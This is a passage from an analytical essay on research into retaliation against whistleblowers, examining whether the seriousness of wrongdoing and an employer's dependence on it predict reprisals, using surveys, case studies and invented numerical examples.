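ECI's U.S. retaliation rate almost doubled between 2017 and 2020 and had nearly returned to its earlier level by 2023. It seems unlikely that employers' willingness to retaliate changed that much. Differences in sampling or wording could explain much of the movement, and so could the pandemic. Worldwide, 46% of people who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation in both ECI's 2020 and 2023 reports, according to Jaclyn Jaeger's summary of the 2023 report.

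Survey results on retaliation also depend on how the question is worded and who is surveyed. In the *Global Integrity Report* from the accounting and consulting firm EY, four in ten board members and 16% of employees said they had faced retaliation or had witnessed adverse consequences for someone else who reported. The question combines the two experiences, so neither figure is a retaliation rate. Miceli, then at Ohio State University, and a co-author surveyed 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. Only about 8% said they had experienced retaliation, according to *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a short digest of the results. Reporting is part of an auditor's job, so managers may take it less personally.

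For someone who is deciding whether to report and expects management to find out, the most relevant figure is the retaliation rate among identified reporters at a similar employer. Interviews with known whistleblowers are better evidence of how bad retaliation can get. Comparing serious and minor cases within a single study is the useful way to judge the effect of severity.

### Studies that find more retaliation in serious cases

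*Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), by Rothschild and Terance Miethe, makes the strongest claim that severity matters. It found that reprisals were swifter and harsher when the misconduct was larger and more a part of how the organization normally worked.

Large-scale wrongdoing is often systemic, but not always. A single bookkeeper can embezzle a fortune, and the employer will be glad to hear of it. If the worst retaliation follows reports of systemic misconduct, the cause may be the organization's own stake in the practice more than the severity of the wrongdoing.

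The way researchers find cases can also make retaliation look more common when the wrongdoing is serious. Suppose that 1,000 people report minor wrongdoing and 1,000 report serious wrongdoing, and that employers punish exactly 10% of each group. Journalists like stories about people who were punished for reporting serious wrongdoing, so a researcher finds half of those people and 5% of everyone else. The sample then contains 50 punished and 45 unpunished reporters of serious wrongdoing, and 5 punished and 45 unpunished reporters of minor wrongdoing. The retaliation rate appears to be 53% for serious cases and 10% for minor ones, although it was actually 10% for both.

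Selection can just as easily make retaliation look more common for minor wrongdoing. Suppose there are 1,000 reporters of serious wrongdoing and 1,000 of minor wrongdoing, and that 100 in each group are punished harshly and the rest not at all. If a researcher finds half of the cases where the wrongdoing is serious or the punishment is harsh, and 5% of the rest, the sample will have 50 punished and 450 unpunished reporters of serious wrongdoing (10% punished), and 50 punished and 45 unpunished reporters of minor wrongdoing (53% punished). So selection doesn't show that Rothschild and Miethe were wrong, but a link in a sample of known whistleblowers needs support from studies that found their reporters in some other way.

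Some evidence suggests that people who report serious wrongdoing suffer more retaliation. Near and Miceli (1986), in *Retaliation against whistle-blowers*, studied the predictors and effects of retaliation. Other researchers generally cite the paper for finding that retaliation was more likely when the incident was serious, when management did not support the whistleblower, and when the whistleblower had used external channels.

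The survey of internal auditors also found that they were more likely to suffer retaliation if the wrongdoing had harmed the general public, or if stopping it would hurt the company's performance. Harm to the public is close to what most people mean by seriousness, and it is less open to reinterpretation than a general rating of how bad something was. However, only about 39 of the 490 auditors (8%) suffered retaliation, so every comparison with those who didn't is based on few cases. Most of the wrongdoing was waste, embezzlement or bribery, so the results may not tell us much about dangers to life.

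Auditors whose names came out after an anonymous complaint seemed to fare worse than those who had complained openly. Miceli suggested that managers may see an anonymous complaint as disloyal because the company has no chance to respond to the complainant. People who report serious wrongdoing could therefore face more retaliation if they are more likely to complain anonymously and more likely to be identified afterward.

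### The military base

The most detailed test is by Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*. They surveyed a US military unit in the Midwest with 9,900 employees, about two thirds of them civilians. According to INFORMS, which publishes the journal, 3,288 replied, and 37% of those, about 1,200 people, had observed wrongdoing in the past year. The paper probably draws on the same survey as the 2004 study of reporting at a large military base, since both have the same four authors and the same categories of wrongdoing.

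The team found that women reported more retaliation than men. To test whether the causes differed, it used structural equation modelling. In this method, the researcher first draws a diagram with arrows showing which factors are supposed to influence which others, such as an arrow from the seriousness of the wrongdoing to retaliation. A computer then estimates the strength of all the arrows together, so that each estimate allows for the other factors in the diagram. Comparing the estimates for men and women shows whether an arrow is stronger for one group. The researcher chooses the direction of each arrow beforehand, so the data don't establish it.

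| Factor | Linked to retaliation against men | Linked to retaliation against women |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of support from others | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower's low power | Yes | No |
| Serious wrongdoing | No | Yes |
| Wrongdoing that directly affected the whistleblower | No | Yes |

So seriousness predicted retaliation, but only for women. A senior position protected men and did not protect women, which surprised the researchers.

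It is unclear why seriousness predicted retaliation only against women. One possible reason is that the model's measure of seriousness included the wrongdoer's power. Women who scored high on "serious wrongdoing" may therefore have been reporting someone powerful, who could retaliate more easily whatever the wrongdoing was. The kind of wrongdoing may also matter. The survey covered sexual harassment and illegal discrimination, and women are more often the targets of both. A woman who reports her own harasser is accusing someone with a personal reason to retaliate, and she may well rate the offence as serious. This would fit the finding that wrongdoing that directly affected the whistleblower also predicted retaliation against women.

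Whistleblower Network News' *Research Points to Gender Disparities in Whistleblower Retaliation* describes an experiment that gives some support to the part about power. Kundro and colleagues had participants respond to identically worded objections from "Kevin" or "Kate". Kate received more backlash, and telling participants that the objector had power in the organization helped protect Kevin but not Kate. Because the wording was the same, differences in what men and women report cannot explain the result. But the objections concerned a moral grey area, and the comparison did not vary how serious the matter was.

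The retaliation at the base was also fairly mild by the standard of Rothschild's interviews. INFORMS lists poor appraisals, closer scrutiny by management, verbal harassment, exclusion by co-workers and the withholding of information, and between 10% and 15% of those concerned had experienced each one. A third of the unit replied, and the study could not reach anyone who had already left. It is therefore good evidence about everyday reprisals at one organization but weak evidence about the most extreme ones. The researchers called for studies at other organizations.

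### Studies that point elsewhere

*Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, by Mark Somers and Jose Casal, reports the clearest contrary result. The retaliation that management accountants in the study experienced was unrelated to the type of fraud they reported, which contradicted the 2004 results from the military base.

This result gives some reason to doubt that severity drives retaliation, because the accountants considered some types of fraud more serious than others. If more serious fraud provoked harsher treatment, one would expect at least a weak relationship between the type of fraud and retaliation.

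It is only an indirect test, though, because type is a rough measure of seriousness. The study also covered only financial fraud, so the range of severity was much narrower than on a base where the wrongdoing included both theft and safety problems. A third difficulty is that retaliation is uncommon, so samples of reporters have to be large to reveal differences in it. Suppose that employers punish 10% of people who report one type of fraud and 20% of people who report another. With 100 reporters of each type, the standard error of the difference is

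√(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.05

The true difference of 10 percentage points is only two standard errors, so a study of that size would miss a doubling of the risk about half the time. Failing to find a relationship is therefore much weaker evidence against one than finding that the two rates are within a few points of each other.

The federal figures don't answer the question either. The retaliation rate among identified reporters barely changed between 1992 and 2010, although observers estimated that the wrongdoing cost more in 2010. But comparing years is as weak a test of severity's effect on retaliation as it is of its effect on reporting rates.

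In their 2005 meta-analysis of whistleblowing research, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded instead that contextual variables might be the best predictors of retaliation. These are features of the whistleblower's surroundings rather than of the person or the wrongdoing. Severity could still have a smaller effect, and serious wrongdoing may change the context, for example by making colleagues afraid to be seen with the person who reported it.

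Support from other people is the factor that recurs most often. Rehg and colleagues found that it mattered for both men and women. In an earlier study, *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation*, Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982) surveyed people who had filed complaints of unfair employment discrimination. Organizations were more likely to retaliate against complainants whose cases lacked public support. They were also more likely to retaliate against those they valued for their age, experience or education, contrary to Near and Miceli's 1985 prediction that people who were easy to replace would suffer more.

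Everyone in that study had complained about the same broad kind of wrongdoing, yet their treatment varied with who they were and who backed them, so the type of wrongdoing can't fully explain the differences in treatment. They had also all made formal complaints, and employers might have reacted differently to a quiet word with a supervisor.

### How managers see it

Nearly all the evidence comes from whistleblowers. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 empirical studies of what follows a report. Of these, 31 took only the whistleblower's perspective, two took the wrongdoer's, and one took that of other people, such as colleagues. The review's strict criteria excluded any journal not on a particular list of business and management journals, so it left out some research. But the imbalance is large enough that a wider search would probably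 find it too.

Managers' views are relevant because managers do most of the retaliating. Skivenes and Trygstad (2013), in *Is the Type of Misconduct Decisive for the Perceived Legitimacy of Whistleblowing?*, gave a vignette to about 1,900 managers in large and medium-sized Norwegian municipalities. In the story, a colleague reports a technical services manager's wrongdoing internally, senior people hush it up, and the colleague then goes to the authorities. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read that the manager had taken bribes, and the other half read that he had harassed a subordinate. All of them said whether it was acceptable to report the matter to the relevant authority.

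Skivenes and Trygstad expected managers to be less tolerant of reports about harassment. Corruption is relatively easy to document, while people may disagree about what counts as harassment. Managers may also take a report of harassment as personal criticism. The two researchers had earlier found signs that Norwegian employees who reported absenteeism, poor management or harassment faced tougher retaliation than other whistleblowers.

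| Is it acceptable to report this to the authorities? | Corruption | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 82% | 80% |
| No | 7% | 15% |
| Not sure | 11% | 5% |

Skivenes and Trygstad concluded that managers responded to reports of corruption and harassment in much the same way. They suggested that once misconduct is serious enough to be illegal, managers stop caring whether it is a matter of fact or of judgment. This seems right for most managers, but the share who called the report unacceptable was twice as high for harassment. Among those with a definite opinion, 92% accepted the report of corruption and 84% the report of harassment.

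The gap was wider among managers at the top of the municipal hierarchy, of whom 86% accepted the report of corruption and 65% accepted the report of harassment. About 80 managers responded to each report, so the gap amounts to about 17 people. Skivenes and Trygstad had not predicted this gap, but suggested that senior managers may take a report of harassment as an attack on their leadership because they are responsible for the working environment.

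If this is correct, retaliation may depend less on how much harm the wrongdoing does than on whom the report embarrasses. A bribe can cost a town a lot of money without making the chief executive look bad, while a harassment case may do little financial damage but make the same chief executive look negligent. Harm and embarrassment are easy to confuse because many serious cases also embarrass the people in charge.

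The experiment is limited as evidence about punishment. Managers can disapprove of a report and still leave the reporter alone, or approve in a questionnaire and behave differently when someone reports them. The whistleblower in the story had also acted properly by raising the matter internally first. Norway is also an unusually favourable setting for whistleblowers. Its employees report wrongdoing more often than British and American employees, bring about more change by doing so and suffer less retaliation. Skivenes and Trygstad attribute this to institutions that give workers more influence over management.

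### What else could produce the link?

When researchers do find more retaliation in serious cases, the usual explanation is that employers retaliate more harshly when the accusation is serious, but at least four other processes could produce the same pattern in a survey.

The first involves self-report, because the same person usually tells the researcher both how serious the wrongdoing was and how badly management behaved afterwards. Someone angry with an employer may answer both questions harshly, which is enough to produce a correlation. Someone who has made a grave accusation may also expect reprisals and mistake an ordinary bad appraisal for one. One reason the Board gave for why federal employees might perceive retaliation was that managers explain their motives badly. Managers are likely to explain themselves especially badly when they have just heard a grave accusation and their lawyers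 have told them not to discuss it.

Hindsight can have a similar effect by making wrongdoing look more serious to people who suffered for reporting it. The studies fit this possibility well. Whistleblowers' own judgments of seriousness predicted retaliation against women at the military base, while type of fraud, which hindsight can hardly alter, did not predict retaliation among the accountants. The auditors' survey is the main reason to think that hindsight isn't the full explanation, because whether the public was harmed is a more factual question than how serious the wrongdoing was.

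Researchers could study this better by asking people to rate the wrongdoing when they report it, then recording what happens to them over the next year or two. Few have done anything like this. Edirisinghe and colleagues criticize the field for relying on cross-sectional studies, in which each person is questioned once, even though the events unfold over time.

A third process works through the choice of channel. People who see serious wrongdoing may be more likely to go to a regulator or a journalist, and employers seem to punish external reporting more. Suppose that employers punish 20% of internal reporters and 50% of external ones, regardless of severity, and that 10% of people with minor cases and 50% of people with serious cases go outside. The retaliation rates are then

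minor: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%

serious: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%

In this example, severity raises the risk of retaliation only because it leads more people to report outside the organization. An employee who intends to complain only to a supervisor would face the same 20% risk however serious the wrongdoing. Adjusting for the reporting channel removes the part of the effect that comes from outside reporting. This makes sense for estimating how employers react to the content of a report, but it understates the danger to someone whose case will probably end up with a regulator.

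Some people may also report externally because management has already punished them for an internal complaint. Rehg and colleagues found that women who had suffered retaliation were more likely to say they would report again through external channels, though men were not. A questionnaire that records only which channels people used and whether they suffered retaliation cannot show which came first.

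The fourth process concerns who decides to report, since fear keeps some observers quiet. *The Sound of Silence* (2019), from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, which handles federal whistleblowing in Canada, cites a survey in which 45% of people who had not spoken up gave fear of reprisal as a reason, and 54% thought that a disclosure would make no difference. Nobody can measure how management would have treated these people if they had reported.

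If people who are afraid of retaliation report wrongdoing because it is serious, the mix of reporters changes. Suppose 200 people observe minor wrongdoing and 200 observe serious wrongdoing. In each group, 100 are in a safe position, where management would punish 10% of those who report, and 100 are in a vulnerable position, where it would punish 50%.

| Invented figures | Minor wrongdoing | Serious wrongdoing |
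|---|---|---|
| Safe observers who report | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Vulnerable observers who report | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Reporters who suffer retaliation | 4 + 5 = 9 | 7 + 30 = 37 |
| Retaliation rate among reporters | 18% | 28% |

The retaliation rate rises by more than half, even though management treats each person exactly as it would have over a minor matter. Only people in safe positions report minor wrongdoing, while serious wrongdoing also draws reports from people whom management can easily punish. A survey that measured each reporter's vulnerability could correct for this, and the model of retaliation at the military base did include the whistleblower's power. But such a measure would not capture most sources of vulnerability, such as a grudge with a supervisor or an expiring visa.

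Other errors would hide a real link between severity and retaliation. Casal and Bogui surveyed 330 management accountants for *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing* and found that the intention to leave the organization increased with the seriousness of the wrongdoing. If even some of those people leave, surveys of current staff will miss a larger share of those who saw serious wrongdoing than of those who saw minor wrongdoing. These surveys also miss employees who were fired for reporting. If employers punish the most serious accusations most harshly, staff surveys will miss the cases that would show it.

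## Does retaliation grow when the organization depends on the wrongdoing?

Employers probably retaliate more when they depend on the wrongdoing. The claim is well argued, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Near and Miceli made the argument in 1985, and some later results fit it. For example, Rothschild and Miethe found that reprisals were harsher when the misconduct was part of how the organization normally worked. But very few researchers have measured both how much an employer depended on the wrongdoing and how it treated the person who reported it.

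### Power and dependence

The argument begins with the American sociologist Richard Emerson, who in 1962 described power as the inverse of dependence. One party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. Dependence increases with how much a party needs something and how hard it would be to get elsewhere. A town with a single well depends heavily on the well's owner. If someone digs a second well, the town needs water as much as before, but the first owner loses most of his power.

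Near and Miceli apply the idea of dependence to both the organization and the whistleblower. They expected whistleblowers to depend less than their colleagues on the employer for pay and standing. They predicted that whistleblowers would tend to be younger, with less ambition to rise in the organization, better job prospects elsewhere and more support from family or friends. One early study found that nearly all whistleblowers had such support, but this is weak evidence for the prediction without knowing how many silent observers had it too.

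The employer also depends on the employee, and on the activity the employee has questioned. Its dependence on the wrongdoing is greater when the activity is more critical to the organization and has fewer alternatives. Near and Miceli give the example of a multinational company that must bribe local officials to run sales offices in their country. If the company can find a legal substitute, it can stop the bribes and keep the offices. They suggest offering jobs to the officials' children, though a prosecutor today might treat that as another bribe. If there is no substitute, the company must either keep paying or leave, and Near and Miceli expect it to resist change.

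When an organization depends on wrongdoing, a report threatens something its leaders want to keep. Near and Miceli cite Weinstein's 1979 argument that the more critical the wrongdoing is, the greater the threat to the organization and the more likely the organization is to punish or silence the whistleblower. Punishment can cut the person off from further evidence, make outsiders doubt the accusation and warn colleagues who might do the same. In Proposition 9 of their paper, Near and Miceli predict that organizations highly dependent on wrongdoing are more likely both to refuse to stop it and to retaliate against whoever reported it.

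They also cite Staw and Szwajkowski's 1975 finding that organizations were more likely to break the law when their environment gave them few resources. This supports the idea that dependence leads to wrongdoing, but it doesn't show how employers treat people who report wrongdoing.

### What works in the other direction

Dependence on the whistleblower should make retaliation less likely. In Proposition 8a, Near and Miceli predict that organizations will be slower to punish employees who would be hard to replace. Such employees can resign and take valuable knowledge with them. Outsiders are also more likely to believe a senior expert, so leaders may prefer to fix the problem. Near and Miceli also expect small organizations to retaliate less than large ones, because a large organization can more easily reassign a departing employee's work. This prediction is less convincing. A small firm may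 need each employee more, but its owner is also more likely to be the person accused.

The threat of exposure can also make continuing a once-critical activity more expensive than the alternatives. Near and Miceli describe an organization that learns from an internal report that one of its products may injure people. It may halt production, because otherwise someone may report the danger outside the organization and bring on lawsuits.

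As an invented example of how these forces combine, suppose that giving up the bribes costs the multinational $1 million if it has a legal substitute and $10 million if it has to close the offices. If the bribery continues, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover it, which would cost $30 million. Punishing and discrediting the employee who complained would halve that chance, but losing the employee costs $1 million, or $5 million if the employee is very hard to replace. If a regulator already has the evidence, the chance of exposure is 50% and punishment does not reduce it.

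| Expected cost to the company, $ million (invented) | Legal substitute exists | No substitute | No substitute, employee hard to replace | No substitute, regulator has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, leave the employee alone | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Continue, leave the employee alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Continue, punish the employee | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

If the company has a legal substitute for bribery, its cheapest choice is to stop the bribery and leave the employee alone. Without a substitute, its cheapest choice is to continue the bribery and punish the employee, as in Proposition 9. If the employee is hard to replace, the company continues the bribery but does not punish the employee. Once a regulator has the evidence, the company does best to stop, even without a substitute.

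An employer that stops its wrongdoing can often still be liable for what it did before, which the example leaves out. Suppose the company has a legal substitute, but exposure of its past bribes alone would cost $15 million. Stopping and leaving the employee alone would then cost 1 + 0.2 × 15 = $4 million. Stopping and punishing the employee would cost 1 + 0.1 × 15 + 1 = $3.5 million, making it the cheapest option. An employer might therefore correct the problem and still retaliate, so the two halves of Proposition 9 need separate tests.

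Severity affects the calculation mainly by raising the cost of exposure, which gives leaders more reason both to stop the wrongdoing and to silence anyone who knows about it. If exposure would cost $100 million instead of $30 million, continuing the bribery and leaving the employee alone would cost an expected $20 million, and closing the offices would be the cheapest choice even without a substitute. But halving the chance of exposure would save $10 million instead of $3 million.

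Managers rarely calculate any of this explicitly, and they may punish someone out of anger. Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011), in *Why good guys finish last*, note that earlier research explained retaliation mainly by differences in power and resource dependence, and that relatively little of it examined when and why retaliation occurs. They add the retaliator's emotions, thinking and need for justification. A manager who sincerely believes a practice is harmless may punish a critic without intending to silence anyone. Dependence could still play a part, since people more easily believe a practice is harmless when their business needs it.

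### Serious wrongdoing with high dependence: Jeffrey Wigand

Severity and dependence often go together, so it helps to compare cases where both are high, only one is high, or neither is. Both were high in the case of Jeffrey Wigand, a scientist at the American tobacco company Brown and Williamson.

Johnson's *Whistleblowing* (2002) describes the case of Wigand, who was a tobacco company's vice president of research and development from 1989 to 1993. He was in charge of hundreds of scientists and workers and earned about $400,000 a year. He wanted to develop a cigarette with fewer carcinogens and to change or remove cancer-causing additives and flavourings. The company resisted, and it fired him after he confronted the chief executive about this.

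In 1994 Wigand took his allegations to the Food and Drug Administration, and then to the Justice Department. He accused Brown and Williamson of using additives to manipulate nicotine delivery, editing incriminating data out of its reports, and misleading the public about how addictive tobacco is. He also testified in several lawsuits, including one in which the attorneys general of forty states sought to make the industry pay for illnesses caused by smoking. The parties settled that suit in June 1997. Brown and Williamson responded to Wigand with lawsuits and negative publicity, and he said it also threatened him physically.

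If the allegations were right, the company depended heavily on the practices, because nicotine keeps smokers buying cigarettes. It is harder to judge whether the company had an alternative. Wigand evidently thought he was offering one, a "safer" cigarette. But selling it would have come close to admitting that the company's other cigarettes were dangerous, so his employers may have found his alternative as threatening as a report to a regulator.

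Wigand's rank and salary did not protect him, which fits poorly with a simple reading of Proposition 8a. Part of the explanation may be that a company can value its head of research and still be able to replace him. The case also shows that an employee can still depend on a company after leaving it. Wigand had signed a nondisclosure agreement and would lose his company benefits if he broke it. After firing him, the company no longer had power over his salary and career there, but it kept some power over what he said.

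Wigand's is only one case, and a famous one, dramatized in the film *The Insider*. It can't show whether the severity of the wrongdoing or the company's dependence on it provoked the retaliation, because both were high.

### Serious wrongdoing with low dependence: Nancy Kusen

Nancy Kusen was a contracting officer for the US Defense Logistics Agency in Pittsburgh. According to Johnson, she told her managers in 1984 and 1985 about suspected irregularities in contracts with the Elliot Company, a subsidiary of United Technologies. Her managers and the local office of the Defense Department's criminal investigators refused to act.

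From June 1986 to March 1987, Kusen sent 26 letters to the department's hotline, 24 of them with supporting documents. She alleged fraud, collusion, duplicate charges and defective workmanship. An estimated $6–7 million was recoverable. The hotline sent the case back to the same office and agent who had failed to investigate it, and a year later closed it as unsubstantiated. Meanwhile, Kusen received lower appraisals and missed a promotion.

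An independent Navy pricing unit finally vindicated her when it found an overcharge of $133,317.60 on one order of 26 rotor assemblies, or about $5,100 each. The department removed four managers for retaliating against her and gave her awards and a promotion.

The government was the victim of the overcharges and didn't depend on them. Stopping them would have saved it money. If organizations retaliated only when they depended on the wrongdoing, nobody would have punished Kusen.

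One explanation is that severity provokes retaliation even without dependence. Another is that the people who punished Kusen depended on the wrongdoing staying hidden, because they had refused to act on it and would look negligent if she was right. Near and Miceli recognize that a "dominant coalition" of members makes an organization's decisions, but Proposition 9 concerns what the organization as a whole depends on. The managers who handle a report may have a lot to lose from it even when their employer has nothing to lose.

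Position could matter as well as need. *Whistleblowing and power* treats power as the product of a person's place in a network, so the power of the whistleblower, the wrongdoer, the victim and the recipient of the report depends on the connections between and around them. This fits Kusen's experience. When the hotline referred her complaint back to Pittsburgh, the case was left with people who had already declined to investigate it, even though her managers were no more useful to the Defense Department than before. She prevailed when a unit outside that group examined the prices.

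### Minor wrongdoing, with and without dependence

An employer can also depend on minor wrongdoing. Imagine a delivery firm whose 1,000 drivers each skip ten minutes of their legally required break every day. Each violation is trivial, and a driver who complained might expect the firm to ignore the complaint. But if every driver took the full break, the firm would need about 167 more hours of work a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts, to make up the time. If dependence drives retaliation, the firm may react much more harshly than the size of the offence would suggest.

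Tom Reay's case involved minor wrongdoing and little dependence. Johnson recounts that Reay, who was in charge of electronic repairs on a US Navy repair ship in 1986, noticed suppliers overcharging for parts. One contractor charged $18 for indicator bulbs that he could buy at a shop for 15 cents. He telephoned the Defense Department hotline every Friday with a list of the items he had bought more cheaply. Colleagues told him to watch out, but after he left the Navy, it sent him a $500 award for his "light bulb suggestion".

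| Case | If only severity drove retaliation | If only dependence drove it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, high dependence (Wigand) | Likely | Likely | Dismissal, lawsuits, negative publicity |
| Serious, low dependence (Kusen) | Likely | Unlikely | Poor appraisals, no promotion, later vindication |
| Minor, high dependence (delivery firm, invented) | Unlikely | Likely | – |
| Minor, low dependence (Reay) | Unlikely | Unlikely | $500 award |

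Four examples can't test a theory, especially when one is invented. Reay also risked unusually little by reporting. He didn't plan a naval career, joked that the worst the Navy could do was kick him out, and had already left when the award arrived. His low dependence on his employer could explain his good fortune just as well as the Navy's low dependence on overpriced bulbs could.

The cases that best separate the two explanations are those where severity and dependence differ, and an ordinary survey may contain too few of them. Suppose that employers punish 40% of people who report wrongdoing the employer depends on and 10% of people who report other wrongdoing, and that severity makes no difference. Suppose also that employers depend on 60% of serious wrongdoing but only 20% of minor wrongdoing. The retaliation rates are then

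serious: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%

minor: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

Severity had no effect on the risk of retaliation in this example, but a researcher who recorded only severity would conclude that it nearly doubled the risk. Some of the link between severity and retaliation in real surveys may arise in this way. If severity is the real cause, a researcher who records only dependence could also mistakenly attribute its effect to dependence.

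### Tests of dependence on the wrongdoing

Near and Miceli returned to the subject in *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), which presents a model of when reporting gets wrongdoing stopped. They called research on this question "woefully absent". Their model has five groups of influences: the whistleblower, the person who receives the report, the wrongdoer, the wrongdoing (including the organization's dependence on it) and the organization. Because the model concerns whether reports succeed, most of the work that followed from it contains little about retaliation.

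Van Scotter (2005), in *What difference can one person make?*, used survey data to test part of Near and Miceli's theory, which predicts that whistleblowing succeeds more often when the organization depends on the whistleblower and less often when it depends on the wrongdoing. He found that both kinds of dependence predicted how effective the whistleblowing was, while the whistleblower's demographic characteristics did not. Both predictors were statistically significant, but that doesn't by itself show that the effects ran in the predicted directions or were large.

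The result suggests that employers' responses vary with their dependence on the wrongdoing, which gives some support to the half of Proposition 9 about refusing to stop. It doesn't show that dependent employers punish more. In the bribery example, an employee who is hard to replace goes unpunished while the bribery continues, so a report can fail without provoking retaliation. An employer might also stop the wrongdoing and still punish the person who reported it.

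*Whistleblowing studies in accounting research* (Gao and Brink, 2017) reviews experiments under the five headings of the 1995 model, including factors that affect how much the organization depends on the wrongdoing. Financial statement fraud, in which a company misstates its accounts, can help the company raise money, at least for a while, whereas theft only costs it money. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) describes a study in which employees were less likely to report financial statement fraud than theft.

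This is consistent with the idea that observers hesitate to report wrongdoing when their employer benefits, but it is weak evidence about dependence. Misstating the accounts usually requires senior managers, while a junior employee can steal, so employees may be more afraid to report misstatements because they would be accusing their bosses. Evidence of fraud may also be harder to interpret than evidence of theft. The experiments in this literature test what would make someone report, so even a perfect one would not show how the employer would treat that person afterwards.

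In Miceli's survey of internal auditors, the closest thing to a direct test, retaliation was more likely if stopping the wrongdoing would have hurt the company's performance. That measure roughly captures whether the activity was critical, but not whether the company had an alternative. Auditors should be better than most employees at judging what a practice is worth to the business.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because so few of the auditors suffered retaliation. Suppose that 147 of the 490 (30%) thought that stopping the wrongdoing would hurt performance, and that 20 of those 147 (13.6%) suffered retaliation, compared with 19 of the other 343 (5.5%). The difference of about 8 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14 points, so the true effect could be anything from modest to very large.

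Hindsight could also produce this link, since an auditor who loses a promotion after reporting a practice might conclude that the company badly needed the practice. Profit figures are a partial check, and researchers could ask people uninvolved in the dispute how much the practice was worth.

Studies of retaliation may also miss some of the effect because, as Near and Miceli point out, observers may be less likely to report wrongdoing if they think their employer needs it and so won't stop it.

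### Tests of dependence on the whistleblower

The evidence on whether being hard to replace protects people is more direct but contradictory. Parmerlee, Near and Jensen found that employers retaliated more against the discrimination complainants they valued, the opposite of what Proposition 8a predicts. Near and Miceli called that study's measures of dependence crude and its results mixed.

The criticism of the measures seems fair, because an employer may value someone's experience and still have several other people who could do the job. But the result might also be real. People are more likely to believe a respected employee, which is one reason Near and Miceli expected employers to correct the problems such a person reports. If the employer is determined to continue the wrongdoing, though, that credibility makes the employee more dangerous, and leaders have more to gain by discrediting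 them. So being valuable may protect employees least when the organization depends most on the wrongdoing. Wigand's dismissal is consistent with this, but it has many other possible explanations.

At the military base studied in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, low power predicted retaliation only against men, so general rank may be a poor guide to how much an employer needs a person in a particular dispute. Leverage also depends on context, according to The Psychologist's digest of the 2012 paper by Miceli, Near and two colleagues. A finance specialist, for example, may have influence over a financial matter but little over a case of age discrimination.

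An engineer who understands a faulty design better than anyone else has this kind of leverage. Managers need the engineer's expertise if they want to fix the design, but only the engineer's silence if they want to ship it. The same expertise can therefore lead to a promotion or a dismissal, depending partly on whether the company can do without the faulty design. A researcher who measured only the engineer's value to the company would average the two situations together and might find no effect. This is one reason mixed results on Proposition 8a don't count strongly against it.

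### A better test

Researchers could test Proposition 9 more directly by adapting the experiment that Skivenes and Trygstad ran with Norwegian municipal managers. Each manager would read about a colleague who reports a problem. The researchers would randomly vary how much harm the problem does and whether the organization could operate without it, using all four combinations. The managers would then say whether they would discipline the colleague, reassign them or leave them alone.

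With 1,900 managers, as in the Norwegian study, about 950 would read a high-dependence version and 950 a low-dependence one. If roughly 20% supported some kind of punishment, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

√(0.2 × 0.8/950 + 0.2 × 0.8/950) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points, so the experiment would usually detect a true difference of 5 points or more. Some managers would no doubt hide their willingness to punish, as people do in any questionnaire. To distort the comparison, though, they would have to hide it more in one version than in another, and since each manager would read only one version, they would have no easy way to know what the researcher was comparing.

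## When seriousness raises both the reason to report and the risk, which wins?

The reason to report usually outweighs the risk when the employer can do without the wrongdoing. When the employer depends on it, many observers will probably stay silent, mainly because they expect a report to change nothing and partly because they fear punishment. The best evidence that futility deters people more than fear does comes from American civil servants, who rarely lose their jobs for reporting, so fear may matter more to people with more to lose.

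### The observer's choice as a sum

In the terms of expectancy theory, an observer reports if

p × S > r × C

Here p is the report's efficacy, meaning the chance that it will stop the wrongdoing. S is the value the observer places on stopping it, which rises with perceived seriousness, r is the chance of retaliation, and C is how bad retaliation would be for the observer. S and C are measured on the same arbitrary scale, so only their relative size matters.

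A more serious case may also change p and r, and the direction depends on the employer. An employer that can easily stop a dangerous practice has good reason to do so. But one that depends on the practice is more likely to refuse and to retaliate, as Near and Miceli's Proposition 9 predicts. In each of these three invented cases, the observer loses 30 if the employer retaliates.

| Invented figures | Minor wrongdoing | Serious, employer can do without it | Serious, employer depends on it |
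|---|---|---|---|
| Value of stopping it (S) | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Chance that reporting works (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of retaliation (r) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| p × S | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| r × C | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Difference | +4 | +21 | −12 |

The observer narrowly decides to report the minor wrongdoing. If the wrongdoing is three times as serious and the employer can do without the practice, the case for reporting is much stronger, even though retaliation is more likely. If it is that serious but the employer depends on the practice, the observer stays silent.

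The lower chance of success causes this reversal. The difference falls by 33 between the last two columns, with 24 coming from the lower p (0.4 × 60) and 9 from the higher r (0.3 × 30). If only the risk of retaliation had changed, the observer would compare 30 with 18 and still report. Even if retaliation were certain, the two sides would be equal at 30. If only the chance of success had changed, the difference would be 6 − 9 = −3 and the observer would keep quiet.

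Greater seriousness can't easily make reporting worthwhile in the last case. With p at 0.1 and r at 0.6, S would have to exceed 180, three times its value in the table. A better chance of success would do it more easily, since p only has to exceed 0.3.

All of this depends on C being small compared with S. Suppose the harm from retaliation, C, is 80, perhaps because the observer's visa depends on the job. The middle case is then 30 − 24 = +6, and either change alone lowers it to −18. At this value of C, futility and fear matter equally, and at higher values fear matters more.

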